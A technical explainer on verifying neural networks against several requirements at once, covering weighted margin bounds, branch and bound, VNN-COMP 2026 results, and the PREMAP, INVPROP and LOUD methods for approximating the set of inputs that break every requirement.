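Suppose the same example network has to meet two different requirements, y₂ ≤ 0.5 and y₁ ≥ 0.25. Their margins are 0.5 − y₂ and y₁ − 0.25. The input (1, 1) gives y₂ = 1, which breaks the first requirement, and the input (0, 0) gives y₁ = 0, which breaks the second. A verifier that bounds each margin separately will find that both can be negative, reaching −0.5 and −0.25 or lower. More accurate bounds cannot rule out either violation, because both occur.

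They never occur together, though. The outputs are y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₁ − h₂, so y₁ − y₂ = 2h₂, which is never negative. An input that broke both requirements would need y₂ above 0.5 and y₁ below 0.25, and therefore y₂ above y₁. Adding the margins turns this into a proof that a verifier can find:

(0.5 − y₂) + (y₁ − 0.25) = 0.25 + 2h₂ ≥ 0.25.

Two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum, so every input meets at least one of the requirements.

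The proof depends on α, the slope of the relaxation. Replacing h₂ with α(x₁ − x₂), which can be as low as −α, gives a lower bound of 0.25 − 2α. This bound is positive only if α is below 0.125. A verifier that fixed α at 1 would get a bound of −1.75, which is inconclusive.

The proof also depends on adding the margins before relaxing the ReLUs, because the two h₁ terms then cancel exactly. If the verifier instead bounds each margin first, it uses the upper line for h₁ in one and the lower line in the other, so the terms no longer cancel. At the input (0.55, 0.55), the first margin's bound is then −0.05 and the second's is at most −0.15, whatever the slopes. Both are negative, so combining them afterwards can't give a proof.

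With more requirements, the verifier gives each margin mᵢ a weight λᵢ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The largest margin is always at least as big as the weighted average, so if

λ₁m₁(x) + … + λₙmₙ(x) > 0 for every allowed x,

then no input breaks all n requirements. The verifier looks for the weights that make the minimum of this average as high as possible. Mathematicians call such weights Lagrange multipliers. Giving one requirement a weight of 1 and the others 0 is the same as checking that requirement alone, so with the best weights, joint bounding is never worse than separate bounding. The weights also remove the scale problem from the proof, since a small weight can offset a margin measured in thousands.

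Banerjee and Singh apply this idea to a network that classifies two images, asking whether one small perturbation, added to both, can make the network misclassify both. Even when no common perturbation exists, each image may have one that works on it alone, and then a method that treats the images separately cannot prove that they are safe from a common perturbation. Their tool, RACoon, adjusts the two weights together with the slopes used for both images. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also gives every constraint a multiplier, including constraints on the differences between two runs.

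Weights alone do not always prove that no input breaks all the requirements. For example, suppose a model takes an input x between −1 and 1, and its outputs a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) must each stay at or below 0.25. They cannot both exceed 0.25, because one of them is always zero. With weight λ on the first requirement and 1 − λ on the second, the average margin is 0.25 − λ at x = 1 and λ − 0.75 at x = −1. No λ makes both positive, since it would have to be below 0.25 and above 0.75. Splitting the domain at zero gives a proof, because all the weight can go on the second requirement when x is positive, where b is zero, and on the first when x is negative, where a is zero.

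### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this kind of split until it has dealt with every part of the domain. After a failed attack, a typical verifier proceeds as follows:

1. It computes limits l and u for every neuron over the current part, which at first is the whole domain.
2. It adjusts the weights and slopes to raise the lower bound on the average margin.
3. If the bound is positive, it discards the part, which cannot contain a joint violation.
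4. Otherwise it splits the part in two, either by halving the range of one input or by choosing a neuron with l below zero and u above it. In the second case, the neuron is active in one half and inactive in the other, and needs no relaxation in either.
5. It repeats the process on the new parts. If none are left, it has a proof. It can also stop because it finds a witness or runs out of time.

Splitting on a neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which may cut diagonally across the input ranges. The verifier can include this condition through another multiplier. As *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains, for any λ ≥ 0, the minimum of f(x) + λg(x) is a lower bound on the minimum of f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after the numbers it adjusts, where α stands for the slopes of the lower lines and β for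 the multipliers for the splits. It improves both by gradient ascent on a graphics processor. The verifier also includes Kotha and colleagues' method, which uses the conditions on the outputs to tighten the limits on earlier neurons.

Linear relaxation alone is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a true statement. Splitting on neurons makes the method complete, given enough time, because a linear program gives an exact answer once every neuron in a part has a fixed state. In the worst case the search has to go through every activation pattern, but most searches stop much earlier. Reluplex extends the simplex method for linear programs instead of building on the bounds described above, and it splits on a neuron only after repeated attempts to satisfy its ReLU condition have failed. On property 3 it still needed about 1,240 splits per network, but it nested them only about 22 levels deep in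 networks of 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the neurons fixed the states of all the rest.

### How large a problem current verifiers can solve

The main public test of these tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on hardware of equal cost. The 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid witness earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that every benchmark (a group of related instances) counted equally. The table shows the top six of the 13 tools, along with SuperSimple, which tries an attack and a linear relaxation but never splits.

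| Rank | Tool | Score | Witnesses | Proofs | Wrong or missing witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |

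α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, or 94 percent. It had also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report. Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

SuperSimple found 85 percent as many witnesses as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. A plain attack is therefore often enough to find a violation when one exists, and the more elaborate methods matter most for proving that none does. One exception is SoundnessBench, a benchmark with witnesses deliberately hidden where gradient attacks tend to miss them. α,β-CROWN found 45 of these and SuperSimple found none.

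We can learn little about joint violations from most of these totals. A classifier is robust around an image if no small perturbation changes its answer, so robustness is violated if even one wrong class scores higher than the right one. With 100 classes, the verifier can check the 99 inequalities one at a time. In the safeNLP benchmark, which supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances, the networks have only two classes, so a violation is a single inequality.

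The sat_relu benchmark is a better test because a witness must satisfy two conditions that are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. Each of its 100 networks encodes a random logical formula. The first condition is that the output y₁ is at least 1, which holds if the inputs satisfy the formula. The second is that y₂ is at most 0, which holds if and only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. If the networks encode clauses in the way described earlier, setting every input to one half meets the first condition, whether or not the formula has a solution.

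Of the 100 formulas, 50 have solutions and 50 do not. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, answered all 100 correctly. NNV found a solution for each of the 50 solvable formulas but could not prove that any of the others had none. These networks are small, with between 2 and 100 inputs and at most about 35,000 parameters. Tools have improved considerably on ACAS Xu, where some properties also require several inequalities at once. For property 1 alone, Reluplex took more than four days of computing time on 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of about two minutes per instance.

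Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the allowed changes are small. VGG16 is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and its benchmark contains 18 instances, which allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18. On two vision transformers with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, where each pixel value could change by 1/255, it proved only 123 of 200 instances within 100 seconds each.

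The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons can change state within the allowed inputs. Transformers also contain several other nonlinear operations that need their own relaxations. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known witnesses, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports proofs.

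In both of these benchmarks, any wrong class counts as a violation. A benchmark based on YOLO, an object detector, comes closer to testing joint violation on images. The network passes if at least one of its bounding boxes still identifies the object, so a violation requires every box to fail on the same input. α,β-CROWN proved that no violation exists in 66 of the 72 instances. A verifier can prove this without joint bounding whenever one box never fails, so the result does not show how well the tools would handle cases in which each box fails on some input.

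### Witnesses close to a boundary

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network and input. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting witnesses that missed a condition by a small tolerance. With joint violations, a witness can then be accepted even when no input breaks all the requirements. Suppose one requirement is that an output is at most 6, and another is that it is at least 5.9999. No number breaks both, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on each, every output between 5.9999 and 6 would count as doing so. One tool could then prove that no joint violation exists while another produced an accepted witness.

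In 2026 the organisers required every witness to meet the original input conditions exactly. They then recomputed the outputs with a fixed version of a standard program. If the outputs also met their conditions exactly, the witness counted as correct, and any tool that had reported a proof for that instance lost points. If the outputs missed their conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the witness still received full points, but the witness did not count against any tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the recomputed outputs are rounded.

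Rounding affects proofs as well. Many verifiers treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network uses rounded ones. In VNN-LIB 2.0, the tester must specify which kind of arithmetic a query refers to. If the query uses the type "real", the solver is allowed to analyse the idealised network, and Roy and colleagues warn that its answer may then be wrong for the deployed one. A type such as "float32" specifies rounded arithmetic instead.

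## Bounding the set from inside and from outside

A witness shows that joint violations exist, but not how far they extend. The linear bounds that verifiers compute can approximate their extent. A linear bound on an output is also an inequality on the inputs, so it divides the input space along a flat boundary, and several such boundaries enclose a region. Lower bounds give an inner approximation of the joint violation set, and upper bounds give an outer one.

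### From bounds on outputs to regions of inputs

PREMAP, built by Zhang and colleagues, first adds a linear layer to the network that computes a score for each inequality describing the failure. For a requirement that y₁ be at most 0.5, the score is y₁ − 0.5, the margin with its sign reversed. A tester who wants joint violations enters the negation of every requirement, and an input breaks them all when every score is positive. (PREMAP also accepts scores of exactly zero, which usually adds only boundary points.) Requirements that can fail in several ways need separate runs or extra neurons, as they do in a verifier.

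Linear relaxation then gives each score a lower and an upper bound, both linear functions of the input that hold throughout the domain. A score is at least zero wherever its lower bound is. The inputs where all the lower bounds are at least zero therefore form a polytope inside the joint violation set. The inputs where all the upper bounds are at least zero form a polytope that contains the whole set.

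For the two-neuron example network and its requirements y₁ ≤ 0.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.25, the scores are

s₁ = h₁ + h₂ − 0.5 and s₂ = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25.

The sums that enter the two ReLUs both range from −1 to 1 on the unit square. With slope 1, the lower line for h₁ is x₁ + x₂ − 1. Since h₂ has a minus sign in s₂, a lower bound on s₂ needs the upper line for h₂, which is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Together they give

s₂ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 1.75,

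so every input with x₁ + 3x₂ above 3.5 breaks the second requirement. In s₁ both neurons need lower lines. With slope 1 for each, s₁ ≥ 2x₁ − 1.5, so every input with x₁ above 0.75 breaks the first requirement. The inputs that meet both conditions fill 3.1 percent of the square. The true joint violation set fills 12.5 percent, so this inner region covers a quarter of it.

The upper bounds are less accurate here. The bound on s₁ is x₁, which is never negative on the square and so excludes nothing. The bound on s₂ is 1.5x₂ − 0.5x₁ − 0.25, which excludes a third of the square. The outer region is the other two thirds, which is more than five times the area of the true set.

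### Tuning the bounds together

PREMAP can enlarge the inner region by changing the slopes of the lower lines. If the slope for h₂ in s₁ is 0 instead of 1, the first condition becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the inner region grows from a quarter of the joint violation set to a third.

A tester who cared only about the first requirement would choose slope 1 instead, because the resulting condition, x₁ ≥ 0.75, covers 25 percent of the square, while x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 covers only 12.5 percent. But much of the added area lies where the second bound is negative, so that part is outside the joint region. PREMAP therefore tunes the slopes for all the scores together to enlarge the region where all the bounds hold.

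To measure that region, PREMAP draws random points from the domain and finds the share on which the smallest lower bound is at least zero. A small change of slope usually leaves this count unchanged, so the count gives gradient methods nothing to follow. PREMAP replaces it with a smooth version in two steps. It first replaces the smallest of n bounds, g₁ to gₙ, with

−log(e^(−g₁) + … + e^(−gₙ)).

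This smoothed minimum is never above the true minimum and at most log n below it (about 0.69 for two bounds). Unlike the true minimum, it changes when any bound changes, though it is most sensitive to the lowest. PREMAP passes it through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which is close to 1 for large positive t and close to 0 for large negative t. The average of these sigmoid values over all the points is a smooth stand-in for the region's share of the domain, and gradient ascent can increase it.

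The smoothing affects only the choice of slopes. PREMAP builds the final region from the bounds, which are valid for any slope between 0 and 1. The scale problem is therefore less serious here than in a search. A score measured in thousands can make the tuning ineffective, but it cannot put a wrong input into the region. The tester can also rescale the score without changing where it is positive.

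### Splitting until the region is large enough

One polytope is rarely a good approximation, so PREMAP splits the domain in two and repeats the calculation on each part, where the bounds are usually tighter. The final region is the union of the non-empty polytopes from all the parts, which do not overlap. Splitting the example network on h₂ makes that neuron linear on each side of the line x₁ = x₂. The lower bounds on both sides then give exactly the polygons found earlier, so the inner region covers the whole set. This happens even though h₁ is still relaxed, because h₁ is active at every joint violation and its lower line is exact there. The outer region shrinks from 67 to 42 percent of the square, and a second split, on h₁, makes it exact.

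Larger networks need many more splits, and the order matters. PREMAP always splits the part with the largest estimated difference in volume between the true set and its approximation. It can do this in two ways, and the user chooses one for the whole run:

- **Splitting an input.** PREMAP tries halving the range of each input in turn, computes the polytopes that would result and keeps the split with the best smoothed volume. An earlier version used the unsmoothed volume, which is often zero for every option at the start, when the polytopes are still empty. Smoothing reduced the number of polytopes in inner regions by 44 percent on average, and the time by 51 percent.
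- **Splitting a neuron.** PREMAP chooses the neuron that divides the sampled points most evenly between its active and inactive states. This works better with hundreds of inputs, where trying each one would take too much time and memory.

PREMAP stops when it reaches a chosen coverage, which is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true set. An inner approximation has a coverage of at most 100 percent, and an outer approximation has at least 100 percent. If a user stops it early, the approximation is still valid but less accurate.

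High coverage is hard to achieve when the input has many dimensions, because a region can have almost the right shape and still cover very little of the true set. Suppose the true set is a box in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a small image. An inner box that is 1 percent shorter in every dimension covers only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the true set's volume, or about 0.04 percent.

### Why another requirement can shrink the inner region

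Each added requirement brings another score whose lower bound is somewhat too low. The inner region excludes every input where any lower bound is negative, so these errors accumulate. In the example, before any splitting, the inner region for the first requirement alone can fill 25 percent of the square and so cover 80 percent of that requirement's violations. Adding the second requirement shrinks the true set by a factor of 2.5 but the inner region by a factor of six, so coverage falls from 80 to 33 percent.

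In Dubins rejoin, one of PREMAP's benchmarks, a network steers an aircraft into formation behind a leader by choosing one of four rudder settings and one of four throttle settings. The task is to find all inputs for which it chooses the first rudder setting and the first throttle setting, a condition described by six inequalities. If a tester had forbidden each of those two settings, these would be the inputs that break both requirements at once. Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, found that this task needed disproportionately more polytopes as the input region grew. They attribute this to the larger number of output inequalities and the larger network, which both add to the relaxation error.

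### Using the violations to tighten the outer region

The outer region in the example was loose because PREMAP bounded the neurons over the whole square, including inputs that break neither requirement. INVPROP, the method of Kotha and colleagues, bounds them only over inputs that could be violations. To find the lowest value of some quantity q(x) among joint violations, it gives each score sᵢ a multiplier γᵢ ≥ 0 and minimises

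q(x) − γ₁s₁(x) − … − γₙsₙ(x)

over the whole domain. As with the multipliers that verifiers use for splits, the minimum is a valid lower bound on q for every joint violation. INVPROP relaxes the ReLUs to make the minimum easy to compute and adjusts the multipliers and slopes by gradient ascent.

The quantity q can be a combination of inputs, whose limit gives one flat side of an outer region, or the sum that enters a hidden neuron. A tighter limit on one neuron improves its relaxation, which can tighten the limits on other neurons, including those in earlier layers. INVPROP therefore goes through the layers repeatedly.

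In the example, let q be the sum that enters h₁, which is z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. With the same multiplier γ on both scores, h₂ cancels and the expression becomes

z₁ − γ(2h₁ − 0.75).

At first, z₁ ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line for h₁ is (z₁ + 1)/2. With γ = 1 the minimum is −0.25, so no joint violation has z₁ below −0.25. This lower limit gives a tighter upper line for h₁, and a second round raises the limit to about 0.22. Since that is above zero, h₁ must be active on every joint violation and needs no relaxation. A third round raises the limit to 0.375, the best possible, so every joint violation satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.375. This condition alone reduces the outer region from 67 to 19.5 percent of the square, without any splitting.

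More conditions of this kind would reduce the region further, but only to 14.1 percent. The region that satisfies all such conditions is always convex, meaning it has no dents, but the true set has a dent at (0.75, 0.75). Splitting the domain removes this limit because each part gets its own convex region.

Kotha and colleagues saw this effect on a network trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. They looked for all inputs that the network would still treat as familiar, which form a set that is far from convex. Without splitting the input space, INVPROP found a region 4.39 times as large as the true set. A solver that handled the ReLUs exactly took 26 minutes and still got a ratio of 1.47, because its region was also convex. After splitting the input space into four parts, INVPROP reached 1.14 in 12 seconds.

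### How much tighter and faster INVPROP is

The largest improvement that Kotha and colleagues report, a bound more than 2,500 times tighter, comes from a small control problem with two inputs, position and velocity. They joined ten copies of a three-layer network end to end to find the states from which a controller would reach an obstacle ten steps later. INVPROP's region was 1.46 times as large as the true set, while that of an earlier method, ReBreach-LP, was about 4,000 times as large. INVPROP took 17.9 seconds and ReBreach-LP took 42.9. Much of the difference in size arose because ReBreach-LP's bounds became looser with each step back.

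A second test used a simulated quadrotor with six inputs and went back only one step. INVPROP's box of possible starting positions was 257 times smaller than the one ReBreach-LP found after dividing the problem into 15,625 parts. INVPROP took 214 seconds, about a third of ReBreach-LP's 662.

The network with 167,000 neurons is YOLO, the object detector that also appears in the verification competition. Kotha and colleagues added INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether any small change to an image could make every bounding box fail. They did not compute a region of inputs for this network. YOLO takes 8,112 input values, and the benchmark had 464 instances. After they set aside 348 that the verifier could prove within seconds, 116 remained. α,β-CROWN alone proved 48 of these within five minutes each, and adding INVPROP raised this to 54. The improvement is modest, but the network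 is much larger and the failure requires several conditions to hold at once.

The YOLO experiment applied INVPROP only to the last two intermediate layers to save computation, because tightening the bounds on every layer takes time proportional to the square of the network's depth. The region's shape also causes difficulty when there are many inputs, since a box in d dimensions needs only 2d flat sides, but rounder shapes need far more.

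Zhang and colleagues compared the outer regions computed by PREMAP and a later version of INVPROP. On a parking task with two inputs, INVPROP was slightly tighter and faster. PREMAP was much faster on three larger control tasks and also tighter on two of them. For Dubins rejoin, PREMAP's region was 1.23 times as large as the true set after 9 seconds, while INVPROP's was 1.88 times as large after six minutes. Zhang and colleagues attribute PREMAP's advantage to its choice of splits and suggest combining it with INVPROP's tighter limits on hidden neurons.

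### What PREMAP has handled

The table shows PREMAP's results on four control tasks, using the largest input region that Zhang and colleagues tried for each. VCAS is a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and its row gives averages over nine networks. The coverage targets for inner and outer regions were 90 and 110 percent on VCAS, and 75 and 125 percent on the other tasks.

| Task | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Inequalities | Inner coverage | Polytopes | Time | Outer coverage | Polytopes | Time |
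|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 4 | 21 | 8 | 90.8% | 15 | 11 s | 104.1% | 1 | 1 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 128 | 1 | 75.5% | 66 | 31 s | 124.6% | 22 | 11 s |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 3 | 75.1% | 97 | 76 s | 124.9% | 90 | 72 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 8 | 512 | 6 | 75.0% | 677 | 590 s | 124.4% | 43 | 42 s |

On VCAS, Matoba and Fleuret's exact method needed 131 polytopes and an hour and three quarters, and it could not handle the other three networks. On the hardest task, the computation needed rises quickly with coverage. In the experiments for *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, PREMAP aimed for 90 percent coverage on Dubins rejoin but had reached only 78.7 percent after 656 seconds and 1,002 polytopes.

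Zhang and colleagues also tested a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and six layers of 100 neurons. They wanted the set of inputs near a given image that the network still classifies correctly. These inputs must again satisfy several inequalities at once, one for each wrong digit. When every pixel could change by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, PREMAP reached 75.6 percent coverage in 29 seconds with 40 polytopes. At 0.09, it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes.

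Results were less predictable when a small patch of the image could take any values. PREMAP covered 86 percent of the set in 6 seconds for a 7-by-7 patch in the corner, but only 21 percent after 11 minutes when the patch had one more row of pixels. For a 4-by-4 patch in the centre, it covered only 43 percent after almost 9 minutes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central patches are harder because their pixels affect more neurons, so more neurons can change state.

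### The 2025 extension

Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, changed three parts of PREMAP so that it could handle larger image classifiers:

- **Tighter bounds after a split.** Fixing a neuron as active or inactive restricts the inputs that can reach that part of the domain. The new version carries this restriction back to earlier layers and the input, then recomputes the limits on later layers.
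- **Adaptive sampling.** The number of sampled points in each part falls exponentially as PREMAP keeps splitting. When too few remain, the new version draws more. If random points from the surrounding box rarely land in the part, it uses hit-and-run sampling, which starts from a point inside a polytope, picks a random direction and moves to a random position along that line.
- **A new rule for choosing neurons.** The old rule divided the samples evenly but ignored how much a split would improve the bounds. The new one estimates how much relaxation error the split would remove on the inactive side. Björklund and colleagues tried random combinations of twelve candidate rules, and the old one was among the worst.

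They tested the new version on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 input values. A randomly placed patch, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, could take any colours, so 27 to 108 values varied. The target was 90 percent coverage within ten minutes. The table shows the results for 500 cases per network on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images.

| Network | Version | Cases completed | Average coverage | Average time |
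|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Old | 351 | 71.4% | 188 s |
| Fully connected | New | 408 | 85.0% | 121 s |
| Convolutional | Old | 244 | 50.1% | 314 s |
| Convolutional | New | 358 | 75.1% | 187 s |

Many of these cases were easy and needed no splitting. Among the 342 harder cases for the convolutional network, the number completed rose from 54 to 185, leaving almost half unfinished. The convolutional network has fewer parameters than the fully connected one but takes longer, because its first layer alone has 28,800 neurons.

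Björklund and colleagues also ran the new version on house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and general photographs (CIFAR-10), with the same image sizes, patch sizes and time limit. The running time for traffic signs and house numbers depended strongly on where the patch was, because the sign or digit is usually in the centre.

The reported speed-up on the control tasks is at least ten times, but the individual results only partly support this. With neuron splitting, the new version was 35 times faster on VCAS and at least 16 times faster on the lunar lander, but only about 8 times faster on the parking task. On Dubins rejoin, neither version reached its target within ten minutes, with the old one covering none of the set and the new one covering 21 percent.

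### What is proved and what is estimated

PREMAP's linear bounds prove that every input in its inner region belongs to the set, but its coverage figures are estimates from random samples. PREMAP runs the network on each sampled point to find which points are in the true set, then divides the number in its region by the number in the true set. Björklund and colleagues describe PREMAP's quantitative guarantees as exact rather than statistical, which is true of membership but not of coverage.

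The share of the whole domain that the inner region fills can be calculated exactly. The domain is usually a box, whose volume is easy to calculate, and the polytopes do not overlap, so their volumes add up. But computing the volume of each polytope is feasible only when there are few inputs. In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues wrote that sampling cannot give a sound guarantee of volume, so their algorithm computed the exact volume before confirming that a property held on, say, 90 percent of the domain.

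The later version omits this step. The published algorithm by Zhang, Wang and colleagues confirms the property as soon as the estimated volume reaches the threshold, although their proof of correctness assumes the exact volume. A tester who needs a proof should restore the exact calculation, which may be possible for a controller with four inputs but is unrealistic for an image with hundreds.

The difference matters most when coverage appears complete. On one digit-classification problem, α,β-CROWN could not decide within its time limit whether the network was right on every allowed input. In 3 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered an estimated 100 percent of the region, based on sampling. Full coverage would mean the network was right everywhere, but sampling cannot establish full coverage. If 0.03 percent of the region lies outside the polytopes, 10,000 random points will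 all miss that part about 5 percent of the time.

Random sampling can miss rare joint violations entirely. If they make up a millionth of the domain, 10,000 random points will probably include none, and the estimated coverage is then zero divided by zero. PREMAP also has no basis for choosing which part to split next, because the estimated difference in volume is zero everywhere. A tester can avoid this by first finding a joint violation with an attack and restricting the domain to the region around it, but the results then apply only to that smaller domain.

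The new version also skips one side of a split if no sample falls there. This is safe for an inner region, which can only lose some volume, but it would be unsafe for an outer region because the skipped side might contain violations that the samples missed.

### Inputs between the two regions

An inner and an outer region together divide the domain into inputs that certainly break every requirement, inputs that certainly satisfy at least one, and a gap of undecided inputs between them. After one split of the example network, the first group covers 12.5 percent of the square, the second 57.8 percent and the gap 29.7 percent. The two regions alone are enough to conclude only that joint violations make up between 12.5 and 42.2 percent of the square. The actual share is 12.5 percent, because the gap contains none.

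The gap can be large even when both regions meet their targets. For Dubins rejoin, the inner region has about 75 percent of the true set's estimated volume and the outer region about 124 percent, so the gap is about half as large as the set. If the inner region is empty and the outer one is not, the tester does not know whether a joint violation exists.

Running the network on an input from the gap between the inner and outer bounds shows whether that input is in the set, but not whether its neighbours are. As in verification, splitting on enough neurons closes the gap. Zhang and colleagues do not prove this for splitting on inputs.

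Some uses do not require closing the gap. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* describes a method that retrains a network on its own failures, sampled from an approximation of the violation set. The method checks each sampled input before training on it, so regions the approximation wrongly includes only waste samples, but failures in regions it misses go uncorrected. The approximation only guides training, and a separate verifier has to prove that the final network is safe.

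## Describing the set by a few simple regions

PREMAP's larger inner region for Dubins rejoin, the task of steering an aircraft into formation, had 1,002 polytopes. Each polytope has six inequalities on eight inputs, so the description has more than 48,000 coefficients. An engineer can't learn from such a list when the network fails. The list is also of little use for testing individual inputs, because running the network already shows whether an input is in the set.

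*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* criticises earlier methods for this, and argues that compact regions are easier to interpret and make it easier to steer a deployed system away from risky conditions. Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, met a similar problem with networks that choose the bit rate of streamed video. An exact table of every input and its permitted outputs could have uncountably many entries, so they use boxes, which give each input its own lower and upper limit. Each box must contain a minimum share of the recorded behaviour, which keeps the number of boxes small.

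### What "most general" means for boxes

The weakest precondition for a joint violation is the joint violation set itself, but a limited language, such as boxes or short formulas, may be unable to express that set. The best available description is then a maximal one, which guarantees a joint violation and cannot be made more general within the language without losing that guarantee.

In the two-neuron example network, the largest box inside the joint violation set is the region where x₁ is above 0.75 and x₂ is above 0.625. This box covers 75 percent of the set and misses a triangle to its left, where x₁ is below 0.75 but x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5.

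The box x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.9 covers only 32 percent of the set, but it cannot be enlarged either, because lowering one of its limits would include points where x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5. The same is true of the box x₁ > a, x₂ > 1.5 − a for every a between 0.5 and 0.75, so there are infinitely many maximal boxes. None of them is the most general, because that box would have to contain all the others. Any box that contains both x₁ > 0.75, x₂ > 0.625 and x₁ > 0.6, x₂ > 0.9 also contains the point (0.65, 0.7). Both outputs are 0.35 there, which breaks only the second requirement.

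Outer descriptions avoid this problem because there is always a single smallest box around the set. If two boxes both contain the set, their overlap is also a box that contains it. Here the smallest box is x₁ > 0.5, x₂ > 0.625, and its area is 1.5 times that of the set.

Several boxes inside the set can cover more of it than one. Adding the box x₁ > 0.625, x₂ > 0.875 to the largest box raises coverage to 87.5 percent, but reaching 99 percent takes 25 boxes, because boxes fit a slanted edge badly. If the description can also use sums of variables, two clauses cover the whole set: x₁ > 0.75 and x₂ > 0.625, or x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and x₂ > 0.75.

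Maximal boxes also appear in research on explaining individual classifications. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines an explanation as a range for each relevant feature, such that every input within the ranges gets the same class and no range can be widened without breaking this. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) finds such ranges one feature at a time, keeping each range fixed once it is found.

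The result then depends on the order in which the features are widened. From the witness (0.8, 0.9), widening x₁ first gives the 32 percent box, while widening x₂ first gives the 75 percent box. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes the same bias towards whichever direction comes first. In the paper's two-dimensional views of boxes for a model that predicts heart attacks, the boxes were rectangles, lines or single points. More flexible shapes covered larger areas but did not always contain the boxes.

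In *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024) derive a short condition on each input feature and call the result a weakest precondition, but without this kind of guarantee. They work backwards through each layer using a least-squares solution, which gives a single best-fitting answer, although the exact preimage is a whole region. Their conditions may therefore admit inputs outside the preimage and exclude inputs inside it. The conditions can still serve as a warning signal. On the more accurate models, the tool separated correct predictions from incorrect ones with a recall of 0.98.

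### Synthesising the best description in a chosen language

*LOUD* (Park, Peng and D'Antoni, 2025) defines generality precisely, relative to a language, and gives an algorithm that achieves it for small programs. The user supplies a query, which defines the target set, and a grammar, which defines the language of properties that may describe the set. An implicant is a property that only members of the set have, so it gives an inner approximation. A consequence is a property that every member has, so it gives an outer approximation. An implicant is weakest if no other implicant in the language is strictly more general, and a consequence is strongest if no other consequence in the language is strictly more specific.

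There may be many weakest implicants, so LOUD joins them with "or". A best disjunction is a collection of weakest implicants, none of which contains another, that together cover everything any weakest implicant covers. A best conjunction joins strongest consequences with "and" in the same way. There may be several best disjunctions, but they all describe the same set of inputs. If the language is finite, no other implicant in it can add an input to that set.

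Suppose the language consists of boxes whose limits are multiples of 1/8. The best disjunction for the example network then has two boxes, (x₁ > 0.75, x₂ > 0.625) and (x₁ > 0.625, x₂ > 0.875), and covers 87.5 percent of the set. With multiples of 1/16, it has four boxes and covers 93.75 percent. The best disjunction is judged by the inputs it covers, not by its length, so a richer language can give a longer one.

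The algorithm looks for one weakest implicant at a time and collects examples as it goes:

1. It checks whether the current candidate contains only members of the target set. If not, it records an input that the candidate wrongly includes and builds a new candidate that fits all the recorded examples.
2. If the candidate passes, the algorithm looks for a property in the language that fits the examples and also includes one more member of the set. That property becomes the next candidate.
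3. The new member may be one that no implicant can include along with the earlier ones. If the algorithm runs out of candidates, it drops that member and returns to the last candidate that passed.
4. When no such property remains, the candidate is a weakest implicant. The algorithm then looks for another that covers something new.

On the grid of eighths, the candidate x₁ > 0.75, x₂ > 0.75 passes the first check. The algorithm then finds that (0.9, 0.7) is also a joint violation and tries x₁ > 0.625, x₂ > 0.625 to include it. This box also includes (0.7, 0.7), which is not a joint violation, so the algorithm rejects it. The next candidate, x₁ > 0.75, x₂ > 0.625, passes both checks.

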